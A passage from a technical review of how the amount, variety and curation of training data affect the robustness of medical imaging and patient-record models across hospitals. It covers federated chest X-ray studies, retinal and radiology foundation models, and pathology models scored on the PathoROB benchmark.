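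Whether added data helps also depends on where the model will be used. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained models to predict income from American census records. Adding 12,000 records from California to 4,000 from South Dakota lowered accuracy in South Dakota by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of the five model types. Accuracy rose on a test set drawn from both states.

More recent work also supports checking how similar the data are before combining them. *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained models to outline structures in medical images, adding data in stages, and performance peaked at the stages where the new data differed least from the original. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for comparing data sources, recommends measuring their overlap before pooling them.

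### Studies in which more hospitals helped

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without sharing records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends its parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters and sends the updated model back for another round of training. This deals with much of the privacy problem, but it doesn't by itself stop the model from learning shortcuts or remove the differences between hospitals' data.

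Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, simulated federated training on about 612,000 chest X-rays from five collections. They trained a model on 15,000 images from each of four sites and tested it on the fifth. They compared it with models trained on the same total number of images, 60,000, from a single site. The table shows AUCs averaged over seven labels for a ResNet-50.

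| Unseen test collection | Models trained on one site | Model trained on four sites |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.846 to 0.869 | 0.870 |
| NIH (United States) | 0.707 to 0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert (United States) | 0.730 to 0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC (United States) | 0.745 to 0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.804 to 0.824 | 0.828 |

The four-site model always performed well above the worst single-site model, and in four cases it matched or nearly matched the best one. The exception was CheXpert, where a model trained on MIMIC did better. The same program labeled both collections, which may explain why models transferred so well between them. With the full training sets, the four-site model outperformed the single-site models at all five unseen sites.

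Performance at the participating hospitals depended more on the amount of data. The Vietnamese collection had only 15,000 training images, and joining a five-site federation raised its AUC from 0.887 to 0.944. The two largest collections, with 128,000 and 170,000 images, gained nothing on average. Hospitals with the most data may therefore see the least improvement on their own images from joining.

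*Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* reports that its federated model generalised better than any single-site model, and better than all of them combined.

Rockenschaub and colleagues found a similar benefit in patient records. They used 311,400 intensive-care stays from four sources to build models that predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. When a model trained on one source was tested on another, its AUC fell by as much as 0.21. A model trained on three sources and tested on the fourth was often about as good as the best single-source model. Pooling sources is therefore useful when a developer can't tell which one will transfer best, as it was with the mixed image sources for CLIP.

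The researchers also tried five training methods designed to make models ignore differences between hospitals. None consistently beat simple pooling. One raised the AUC for kidney injury at a Swiss hospital from 0.683 to 0.754, but lowered it at the other three sources.

### What decides whether pooling helps

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used the same four large chest X-ray collections as Compton and colleagues, plus the Vietnamese one, and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They measured AUC separately at each hospital, and AUC depends only on how a model ranks the patients there. If a model underestimates everyone's risk at a hospital but keeps the ranking the same, its AUC doesn't change, but it may miss most of the sick patients, which would show up in worst-group accuracy.

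In the intensive-care study, the pooled models often ranked patients well at a new hospital but frequently overestimated their risk. A hospital that adopts a pooled model may therefore still need some local data to adjust the model's risk estimates.

Pooling data is most dangerous when sick and healthy patients come from different sources. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warned that a model is then very likely to learn a shortcut. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested such a case. Only 149 of their 5,997 breast-screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador were suspicious, so they added abnormal cases from two outside collections. All the normal exams came from the local programme.

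The AUC on local patients fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one outside collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images the model caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%. The images were all processed the same way, yet a classifier could identify which collection they came from almost perfectly. In training, images that looked like they came from an outside collection were always from abnormal exams, a pattern that doesn't help with patients who all come from the local programme.

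The shortcut may not explain the whole loss. The outside collections contained mostly obvious cancers, and one was scanned film. Each training batch also had a fixed number of abnormal images, so the outside cases replaced local ones. The study didn't add normal exams from the outside sources, so it can't show whether a fuller set of patients from the same places would have helped.

The number of sources probably matters too. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) took three small collections of eye photographs, trained models on two and tested them on the third. These pooled models had an average AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.702 for models trained on a single collection. On average, they scored 0.034 higher than models trained on the worse of the two sources and 0.048 lower than models trained on the better one. A pool cut to the size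 of a single collection scored 0.712, so neither more images nor more variety gave a reliable gain.

Each pool had only two sources and fewer than 1,000 training images, far less data than the chest X-ray federation had. Rahman and colleagues got a larger improvement without adding images, by adjusting the colours of every photograph to match the training collection. This raised the average AUC of single-source models from 0.702 to 0.755.

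Even data from many hospitals may not be enough if the label depends on local practice. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will soon need intensive care. Models trained on a multi-hospital database did well on other patients from many hospitals but much worse at one site, where models trained on local records did very well. Whether a child moves to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local rules, and data from other hospitals can't provide information about those local conditions.

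A hospital with plenty of its own data may have little reason to pool it with data from other hospitals. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with a large American collection and concluded that outside data or models were useful only when local data were scarce or unavailable. Simple models also transferred more reliably than complex ones, which often fitted local patterns too closely. The conclusion about outside data applies to a hospital building a model for its own patients. A developer who wants one model to work at hospitals that supplied no data has a stronger reason to train on many sites.

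## 2023 to 2026: size and composition in radiology, eye imaging and patient records

A hospital with little labelled data can start from a foundation model that someone else has pretrained. Developers of medical foundation models often credit large pretraining sets for good results at new hospitals. But using a pretrained model moves most of the demand for data to the pretraining stage, and leaves open how much medical data that stage needs and which patients the data should cover.

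### Fewer labels at new sites

Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, proposed a method called REMEDIS, which trains an image classifier in three stages:

1. Start from a network trained to label the 300 million web images of JFT-300M.
2. Continue pretraining on unlabelled medical images with a contrastive loss, which here treats two altered copies of the same image as a match.
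3. Fine-tune the network on labelled images for one diagnostic task.

The journal version is *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (2023).

The researchers tested REMEDIS on six tasks, each with one dataset from the original setting and one from a new setting. For skin conditions, for example, the original photographs came from an American tele-dermatology service and the new ones from Australian skin-cancer clinics. The baseline in the table skipped the second stage. Neither model had trained on labels from the new setting. Scores are AUCs, except for skin conditions, where they are the share of cases in which the model's top three answers included the right one.

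| Task | Baseline, original setting | Baseline, new setting | REMEDIS, original setting | REMEDIS, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.923 | 0.755 | 0.926 | 0.763 |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 0.891 | 0.718 | 0.902 | 0.731 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.816 | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.798 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 0.916 | 0.791 | 0.954 | 0.876 |
| Colorectal cancer survival | 0.699 | 0.664 | 0.748 | 0.712 |
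| Breast cancer screening | 0.869 | 0.711 | 0.870 | 0.725 |

REMEDIS did better in every new setting, but the drop in performance between settings changed by 0.013 or less in five of the six tasks, and in two of those it grew slightly. Most of the gain was therefore in general performance. The exception was cancer in lymph nodes, where the drop shrank from 0.125 to 0.078. The original slides for that task came from breast cancer patients and the new ones from colorectal cancer patients. The variety of the unlabelled pathology images, which covered 32 types of cancer, may have helped.

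The saving in labels was larger. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on increasing shares of the labelled data from each new setting. REMEDIS matched the baseline's best result with between 1.4% and 33.2% of the labels, depending on the task. On chest X-rays, it reached the lower end of clinicians' performance with 1,179 labelled images from the new hospital. The baseline needed 2,630, and a version pretrained on ImageNet instead of JFT-300M needed 11,959. Such savings matter most where labels take a long time to collect. In the survival task, collecting 645 examples takes more than five years because researchers must wait to see which patients die.

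The pretraining used far more images than it saved in labels. In addition to the 300 million web images, it used 207,032 skin photographs, 2.3 million eye photographs and 50 million patches from 29,018 pathology slides in its second stage. The macular oedema task had about 380 unlabelled eye photographs for every labelled one from the original setting. Azizi and colleagues didn't report how the results changed with the size of these unlabelled sets, so their experiments show that unlabelled images can replace many labels, but not how many unlabelled images are needed.

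Comparing the two baselines gives a rough idea of how much the web images contributed. JFT-300M is about 250 times the size of ImageNet, but pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet changed the baseline's scores in new settings by only −0.001 to +0.034.

### A twelfth of the eye photographs

RETFound is a foundation model for photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Researchers at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London pretrained it on 904,170 photographs, about 90% of them from Moorfields, according to *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. The training program hides parts of each photograph and has the network fill in the missing pixels.

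Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model*, built RETFound-Green, a rival to RETFound, from 75,000 public photographs. They used a twelfth of RETFound's data and about a 400th of the computing. They estimate the cost at under $100, compared with more than $10,000 for RETFound. Their method trains the network to reconstruct abstract features of an image instead of its exact pixels.

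They compared both models with DERETFound, which its developers trained on 150,786 real photographs and more than a million synthetic ones. The table counts the comparisons in which each model was significantly better than the runner-up. The last row comes from Engelmann and Bernabeu (2024), a preprint of the same title that used fewer datasets.

| Test | RETFound | DERETFound | RETFound-Green |
|---|---|---|---|
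| Training and testing on the same dataset | 7 | 11 | 36 |
| Training on one dataset, testing on another | 6 | 17 | 41 |
| The same test in the 2024 preprint | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The first row concerns only accuracy. The other two concern robustness, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's output using images from one country (India, Brazil or France) and tested it on images from another, taken with different cameras. These two rows are based on accuracy on the new images, not on how much accuracy fell. RETFound-Green's advantage on new datasets is less certain over DERETFound than over RETFound, because the preprint found that it tied with DERETFound.

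The number of wins is also a poor measure of how large they were. Engelmann and Bernabeu tested significance on 100 random resamples of the same test images, so even a very small lead counts as a win if it appears in most of them.

RETFound's much larger collection still gave it no general advantage in these tests, on either familiar or new datasets. But RETFound-Green started from DINOv2, which had already learned from 142 million curated images, so the result doesn't show that 75,000 images are enough to build such a model from scratch. RETFound started from a different network, also pretrained on natural images. The two models also differ in training method, network size and image resolution, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of eye photographs.

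### London and Shanghai

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, tested the effect of data composition more cleanly. They pretrained one model on 904,170 photographs from Moorfields and another, with the same design and training procedure, on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. The two sets of photographs came from very different people.

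| | London | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Female | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 45.9% White, 18.7% Asian, 9.2% Black | All Chinese |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 8.7% | 1.4% |

The cameras differed too. London's images came mostly from hospital patients and Shanghai's from community screening.

The researchers tested the models on three tasks at each site: detecting diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels), detecting diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the retina's centre), and predicting ischaemic stroke. They used two pretraining methods and two ways of adapting the models, which made 12 comparisons per site.

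On patients from Shanghai, the two models did not differ significantly in any of the 12 comparisons. On patients from London, they performed similarly in nine comparisons, and the London model was better in the other three, all for stroke. On six public datasets, they did not differ significantly in 18 of 24 comparisons, and each model was better in three of the other six.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that stroke was the exception because it leaves only subtle signs in the shape of the blood vessels, whereas diabetic eye disease causes visible lesions. For tasks like stroke prediction, they recommend a model pretrained on local data where one exists.

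The models' relative performance varied with age, which the overall scores did not show. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's output to detect retinopathy in London patients, the Shanghai model's AUC was 0.073 higher than the other model's for people under 40 and 0.047 lower for people over 70. The two models did about equally well for ages in between. Each model did better for the age group that its pretraining data covered well, and this pattern held for both diseases.

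Ethnicity and sex had no such effect. The Shanghai model was trained only on data from Chinese people, yet in one comparison its AUC for macular oedema in White patients was 0.111 higher than the London model's. A likely reason is that age changes the eye more. Blood vessel measurements differed clearly between age groups, even among Asian women alone, but not between ethnic groups after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

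Zhou and colleagues tested whether filling the age gap would help. They generated 300,000 synthetic photographs with the age profile of Shanghai's under-40s and combined them with 604,170 of the London photographs, keeping the total at 904,170. With both adaptation methods, the new model detected retinopathy in young people significantly better than the London model. Its overall performance was about the same, although it was trained on a third fewer real photographs. The gains were limited to some tasks, and the researchers tried the mixture with only one pretraining method.

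This is some of the best evidence in medicine that composition matters separately from volume, because every model was trained on the same number of images. It doesn't show how few images would have been enough, or how well a finished diagnostic tool would work if moved from London to Shanghai, because the researchers adapted both models with labelled images before each test. The result applies to the model used as the starting point for a local tool, and for most tasks it made little difference where that model came from.

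### From 30,000 to 3.5 million chest X-rays

Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, varied the amount of data by continuing to pretrain two existing models on 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million or 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The models were MedImageInsight, which learns by matching images with text, and RAD-DINO, which learns from images alone. Both had already trained on hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays from elsewhere.

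The main test was to recognise 19 findings, plus the absence of any, in other Mayo patients. The score, the area under the precision-recall curve, rewards a model for finding patients with a condition without raising many false alarms. For N images, the researchers fitted a power law:

score = α × N^k

For MedImageInsight, k was 0.012, so ten times the images multiplied the score by 10^0.012, or about 1.028. For RAD-DINO, k was 0.004 and the gain was 0.9%. If the first trend continued, improving MedImageInsight's score by a tenth would take

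1.1^(1/0.012) ≈ 2,800 times the images.

Starting from 3.5 million, that would mean almost 10 billion chest X-rays. Training time also grew in proportion to the size of the set, from 20 minutes to 41 hours on the same hardware, so these small gains come from more images and more computing together.

With all 3.5 million images, MedImageInsight's average score was 52.8 out of 100, compared with 50.3 for the original model. This average combines findings whose scores had nearly levelled off with others whose scores were still improving. The score for fluid around the lungs rose only from 84.4 to 85.4. The score for rib fractures, which appear in about 2% of the images, rose from 45.1 to 51.8, and 30,000 Mayo images were enough to beat the original model. The score for wrongly placed tubes levelled off quickly, probably because such cases were rare in the data.

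The training and test images for these results came from the same institution, so the results don't measure robustness. Ilse and colleagues also tested the models on two public collections, after training a small classifier or outlining program on each collection's own labels. RAD-DINO's score on about 9,000 X-rays from VinDr, the Vietnamese collection, fell as the number of Mayo images grew, from 60.2 for the original model to 57.7 with all 3.5 million. The researchers see signs that the model was forgetting what it had learned from its earlier, more suitable data. MedImageInsight improved from 52.0 to 58.9 on the same collection, but it needed more than 100,000 Mayo images to beat its original version.

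On the other collection, RAD-DINO improved substantially at tracing the tubes and catheters visible in an X-ray. Its error in outlining feeding tubes, measured as a distance, fell from 38.9 to 24.8. The additional images therefore helped the model on this outside collection but hurt it on VinDr. The size of the loss is uncertain because VinDr is small and the repeated runs varied.

The researchers also tested what labels add when images and reports are already plentiful. They had GPT-4o read the radiology reports and list which tubes were present, then used these lists as labels when pretraining MedImageInsight. About 23% of the X-rays showed at least one tube.

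The model needed about 100,000 images with reports alone to beat the original version at recognising tubes, but about 50,000 when it also had the lists. At the full 3.5 million images, the lists lowered its error in outlining feeding tubes from 58.9 to 49.8. They had almost no effect on recognising other findings in Mayo patients, but raised the average on VinDr from 58.9 to 60.7. Ilse and colleagues caution that this last gain could come from a shortcut, because patients with tubes are often very ill.

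They conclude that developers should select data for the tasks on which a model does badly, and that simply collecting more X-rays is not effective. They also want larger and more varied collections. These aims are compatible, because a developer may have to search a very large collection to find more examples of a rare finding.

### Sharing a model of patient records

A hospital that can't share its patient records may still be able to share a model pretrained on them. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested one pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients at Stanford Medicine in California. The model represents a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, and was trained to predict the next one.

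The researchers tested the model on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and from emergency and intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They used eight tasks, including predicting death, a long stay and dangerously low blood sugar. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on each hospital's own data using gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The table gives the average AUC.

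| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting on local data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, no further pretraining | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, further pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

In the second row, the researchers kept the Stanford model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. This approach's lead over gradient boosting was not statistically significant, but with further pretraining on local records, the lead was significant at both hospitals.

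Guo and colleagues also pretrained new models from scratch on each hospital's records. To match them, the Stanford model needed only 10% of the records in Toronto (up to 160,000 patients) and 40% in Boston (up to 116,000). Many hospitals still could not supply records for that many patients.

The saving in labels was larger. After further pretraining, 128 labelled examples per task were enough to match gradient boosting trained on the full labelled set, which was more than 100 times as large. However, the researchers chose the classifier's settings using a full-sized validation set of labelled patients, so a hospital with only 128 labels in total might do worse.

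The Stanford model performed well given how much of the local data it could not use. It ignored codes outside its vocabulary, so it processed about half as many events as the local model in Toronto and about 31% fewer in Boston. But gradient boosting predicted long stays better at both hospitals, with an AUC of 0.866 in Toronto against the Stanford model's 0.839. Like moves to intensive care, long stays probably depend partly on local practice.

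The source of a shared model also mattered. Guo and colleagues took the model pretrained on Toronto's children and used it in Boston without further pretraining. Its AUC averaged about 0.78 over the eight tasks, lower than that of both the Stanford model and gradient boosting. Toronto had supplied up to 1.6 million patients, more than five times as many as Boston, but they were children and the Boston hospital treats adults. Stanford's records covered both adults and children, but they also covered more patients than Toronto's, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of variety.

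### The case for uncurated data

Advocates of what they call health-system learning argue instead that models become robust by learning from everything a health system produces, with as little selection as possible. Public and curated datasets tend to leave out poor-quality scans, unusual protocols and patients with several conditions at once, all of which occur in clinical use. In *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025) write that training on routine data with little or no curation ensures robustness and covers important rare cases.

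In *Foundation models for radiology*, de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues (2025), from a group of European imaging projects, argue that large unlabelled collections better represent the range of image quality, patients and scanning conditions, and are easier to assemble because nobody has to annotate them. The group still expects bias and poor generalisation to persist, though to a lesser degree, and proposes that hospitals work together to keep testing and updating the models.

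Kondepudi and colleagues trained NeuroVFM on nearly every head and neck scan in the University of Michigan's archive, a total of 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes. They tested it on more than 50,000 scans from the following year. The average AUC was 0.927 for 82 diagnoses on CT and 0.925 for 74 on MRI, higher than for models pretrained on web images or published medical figures. Performance rose predictably as the training set grew from 5% of the archive towards the full archive.

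Some of NeuroVFM's results concern robustness. It performed steadily across scanner manufacturers, magnet strengths and medical centres. A classifier trained on its representations of CT scans could recognise some conditions, such as enlarged fluid spaces in the brain, on MRI scans without further training. Moving from CT to MRI is a much bigger change in how an image is made than switching scanner brands. NeuroVFM also beat the web-trained models on nearly all the public benchmarks tested, which came from outside Michigan. For most of these, the researchers trained a new classifier on the benchmark's own labels, but they applied an Alzheimer's classifier trained on one collection to two others without changing it.

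This is good evidence that routine data can produce a robust model, but much weaker evidence that the lack of curation was the reason. The scanners in the main test were mostly those that had supplied the training data, so steady results across them show good coverage of familiar equipment. The web-trained models had learned from different kinds of images, so NeuroVFM's lead over them reflects the value of real brain scans. The researchers did train other methods on the same Michigan scans, but this isolates the effect of the method. They didn't test the effect of data selection by training NeuroVFM on a curated or balanced set of the same size.

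They also resampled the studies used to teach a language model to write reports from NeuroVFM's output, so that rare diagnoses appeared more often than in the natural mix of cases. They did this because imbalanced medical data can make a model worse. Elsewhere in the same work, a model's skill at each diagnosis rose with the logarithm of the number of positive examples, with no sign of levelling off. Another thousand scans of a common diagnosis would therefore add little, while the same number of a rare one could help a great deal, which is a reason to select for rare diagnoses.

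The London eye model is a further test of the idea, because its training photographs were a random sample of routine images from Moorfields, a busy hospital. About 13,600 of them, or 1.5%, were of people under 40, compared with about 252,000 in the Shanghai set. At that share, Moorfields would have to supply nearly 17 million unselected photographs to match Shanghai's number for that age group.

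## 2025 and 2026: slide count against curation in pathology

Pathology allows a broader comparison of large training sets with well-chosen ones than eye photography or radiology does. Developers have pretrained more than twenty foundation models on between 2,000 and 5.5 million microscope slides each, and most of them have scores on the same robustness benchmark.

For each tile cut from a slide, a model produces a list of numbers called an embedding, and tiles that look alike get similar embeddings. Developers usually keep the model fixed and train a small classifier on its embeddings, for example to detect cancer. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, and the embeddings reflect these differences as well as the biology. A classifier can then use the hospital as a shortcut, as the pneumonia models did with chest X-rays.

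### The robustness index

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its main score, the robustness index, measures whether tiles with similar embeddings tend to share a biological class or a medical centre.

To calculate it, researchers take each tile in turn and find the k other tiles with the most similar embeddings, leaving out tiles from the same slide. These neighbours fall into four groups, depending on whether they match the tile's biological class and whether they match its hospital. Neighbours that match on both or on neither are uninformative, so the index ignores them. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is

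robustness index = S / (S + H)

Here S is the total number, over all tiles, of neighbours with the same biological class but a different hospital, and H is the total with the same hospital but a different class. The index is 1 when all of these neighbours match on class and 0 when all match on hospital.

Take an invented tumour tile from hospital A with 11 neighbours:

| Neighbours | Number | Counts towards |
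|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 6 | Neither |
| Tumour, hospital B | 3 | S |
| Normal tissue, hospital A | 1 | H |
| Normal tissue, hospital B | 1 | Neither |

The index for this tile alone is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If a second tile has only one informative neighbour, from the same hospital but of a different class, the index for the two tiles together is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. Tiles with more informative neighbours therefore have more influence on the index.

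The choice of k also matters. For each model, the researchers find the k at which a tile's neighbours best predict its class, then use the median of these values for every model.

An older score has the same name as PathoROB's but a different scale, so the two can't be compared. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) divides the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital. The first invented tile has nine neighbours with the same class and seven from the same hospital, so its score would be 9/7, or about 1.29. With 50 neighbours per tile, Virchow2 scored 1.2 on this scale and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) also uses the older version, with 25 neighbours.

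The PathoROB index seems to predict how easily a classifier will learn a shortcut. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings of 20 models, gradually strengthening the link between tissue class and hospital in the training data while keeping the number of training examples fixed. Models with a higher index lost less accuracy as the shortcut grew stronger. The correlation between the models' ranking by index and their ranking by how little accuracy they lost was between 0.86 and 0.92 on three datasets. At hospitals that had supplied no training data, it was between 0.65 and 0.84.

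But the index can leave out most of the tiles. On Camelyon, a dataset of lymph-node tissue from two Dutch hospitals, only 10% to 46% of tiles, depending on the model, had any informative neighbours among the 11 closest tiles (k = 11). The nearest informative neighbour was typically about the 149th closest tile. Grisi and colleagues therefore proposed an alternative that scores every tile by comparing its distances to the nearest informative neighbours of each kind. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the index, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. The general ranking is therefore fairly reliable, though small differences between models may not be.

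### Every model recognises the hospital

The PathoROB team found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work with the company Aignostics, a simple classifier could identify a tile's hospital from its embedding with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

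To trace such errors, De Jong and colleagues classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for each mistake. If the hospital had no influence, about one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

Even the best models can be misled by which hospital a tile came from. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found that Virchow2 placed 12.9% of tiles at least as close to tissue of a different class from the same hospital as to tissue of the same class from the other hospital. For Hibou-L, the figure was 99.3%.

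### Six models on a rising line

The best evidence that more slides help is a comparison of six models in *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company Caris Life Sciences on its own pathology model. The table gives the robustness index on PathoROB's three sources of images. TCGA (The Cancer Genome Atlas) is a public collection of tumour slides from many hospitals, and Tolkach ESCA contains tissue from the oesophagus.

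| Model | Pretraining slides | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.747 | 0.902 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.738 | 0.754 | 0.630 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.645 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.814 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.861 |

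The average rises at every step. A straight line fitted to the six models is

index = −0.52 + 0.22 × log₁₀(slides)

A tenfold increase in slides goes with an index 0.22 higher, and an increase of just under threefold goes with one 0.1 higher. This trend is far steeper than the one for chest X-rays at the Mayo Clinic, although the two scores measure different things. For these six models, the link between data and robustness is strong. The number of parameters doesn't explain it, since Prov-GigaPath has 1.1 billion and Virchow2 only 632 million.

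About two-thirds of the average slope comes from Camelyon, where the result depends on how well the models ignore differences between two Dutch hospitals. Separate fits give slopes of 0.45 per tenfold increase in slides on Camelyon, 0.11 on TCGA and 0.10 on Tolkach ESCA. On TCGA and Tolkach ESCA, a gain of 0.1 would take eight to ten times as many slides.

The trend also flattens. Virchow2 used about three times as many slides as H-Optimus-1 but scored only 0.047 higher, less than half the gain the line predicts. The line would reach a perfect index of 1 at about 8.5 million slides, which is hard to believe when every model tested so far still encodes which hospital a slide came from.

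### A weaker trend across twenty models

The six models in the table rank in the same order by robustness as by number of slides, but the relationship is much weaker in a larger group. Grisi and colleagues list slide counts and robustness scores for 20 pathology models, and the rank correlation between the number of slides and the average robustness index on the three sources is only 0.24.

Part of the reason is that slide counts can leave out other data a model benefited from. Six of the 20 models learned from image captions or from another model. Without them, the correlation is about 0.5. In tests reported in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), H0-mini scored 0.814 and Phikon 0.476, although both have 86 million parameters and trained on about 6,000 TCGA slides. H0-mini had learned to imitate H-Optimus-0, so it benefited indirectly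 from the 500,000 slides used to train that model.

Captions may help in a similar way. CONCH used about 21,000 slides for its image network and then trained on captioned pictures from medical articles and teaching material. Its average index in the tests by Grisi and colleagues was 0.805, higher than that of the original Virchow, which used 1.5 million slides. BIFOLD also reports that models combining images with text did well on PathoROB, as did larger models trained on more diverse data. Published pictures probably come from many laboratories, and captions describe the tissue rather than the scanner, but the comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

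Hibou-L is the clearest counterexample to the idea that more slides make a model more robust. Its developers used more than a million slides, but its average index was 0.405, the second lowest of the 20 models. Hibou-B, a smaller model from the same archive, did slightly better at 0.477. GenBio-PathFM had the highest average, 0.853, with about 177,000 slides, some of them from the same source as Hibou's. Its training also combined two methods, while Hibou's used only one.

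DINOv2-B, which trained only on natural images, did better than nine of the 20 models. Its average index was 0.659, compared with 0.588 for Prov-GigaPath and 0.554 for UNI. But its embeddings were worse at identifying the type of cancer on TCGA, with 61% accuracy, compared with 83% for Prov-GigaPath and 81% for UNI. These results show that pathology pretraining can increase a model's sensitivity to which hospital a slide came from faster than its knowledge of biology, which lowers the index even as the model becomes more useful in other ways.

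Comparing models from the same developers removes some of the differences between them. The averages below come from the scores reported by Grisi and colleagues, who used a different selection of TCGA tiles from the one in the first table of models.

| Older and newer model | Slides | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon and Phikon-v2 | 6,000 and 58,000 | 0.453 and 0.437 |
| UNI and UNI2-h | 100,000 and over 350,000 | 0.554 and 0.714 |
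| H-Optimus-0 and H-Optimus-1 | 500,000 and over 1 million | 0.759 and 0.793 |
| Virchow and Virchow2 | 1.5 million and 3.1 million | 0.794 and 0.844 |

Robustness rose with slide count in three of the four pairs. The exception was Phikon, whose new version was no more robust despite using almost ten times as many slides and a network more than three times as large. Of the other three pairs, Virchow is the most informative because both networks have 632 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tiles. Virchow2's tiles came from twice as many slides, which suggests that variety among slides helped even without more tiles. However, its developers also changed the training method.

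Li and colleagues cite a similar finding by Bosch and colleagues in 2026, that variety across slides matters more for learning than the number of tiles taken from each slide. Tiles from one slide share the same patient, stain and scan.

### Midnight-12k

In *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025) pretrained Midnight-12k on a small archive of 12,000 TCGA slides. Filiot and colleagues measured its average index at 0.759, almost the same as the 0.757 of UNI2-h, which used about 29 times as many slides. On the line through the six models, a model trained on an archive of this size would score only 0.37, and matching Midnight-12k's score would take about 680,000 slides.

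The researchers, most of them from the company Kaiko.AI, got more out of each slide in several ways:

- They started from a pretrained DINOv2 network.
- At each step, the training program cut tiles from random positions on the slides and at four magnifications, for a total of 384 million tiles.
- A colour filter removed tiles with little useful tissue, such as those showing mainly fat.
- The program randomly altered the strength of the stains, so that the network would see a wider range of colours than the slides contained.
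- A change to the training loss kept the embeddings of different tiles from becoming too similar.

Karasikov and colleagues tested some of these steps on a smaller network. Changing the loss raised the average score on one set of pathology tasks from 0.704 to 0.754. Adding 80,000 slides from the Netherlands Cancer Institute to the TCGA slides raised the average only from 0.753 to 0.759, and adding 25,000 slides from GTEx, a public collection of human tissue, lowered it to 0.750. These tasks measure general performance, not robustness, so the scores don't show which step produced the high index.

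The variety of TCGA's slides may have helped. They cover 32 cancer types and come from many hospitals, whereas a private archive several times larger may come from a single hospital group. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because Phikon also trained on TCGA slides and scored only 0.476.

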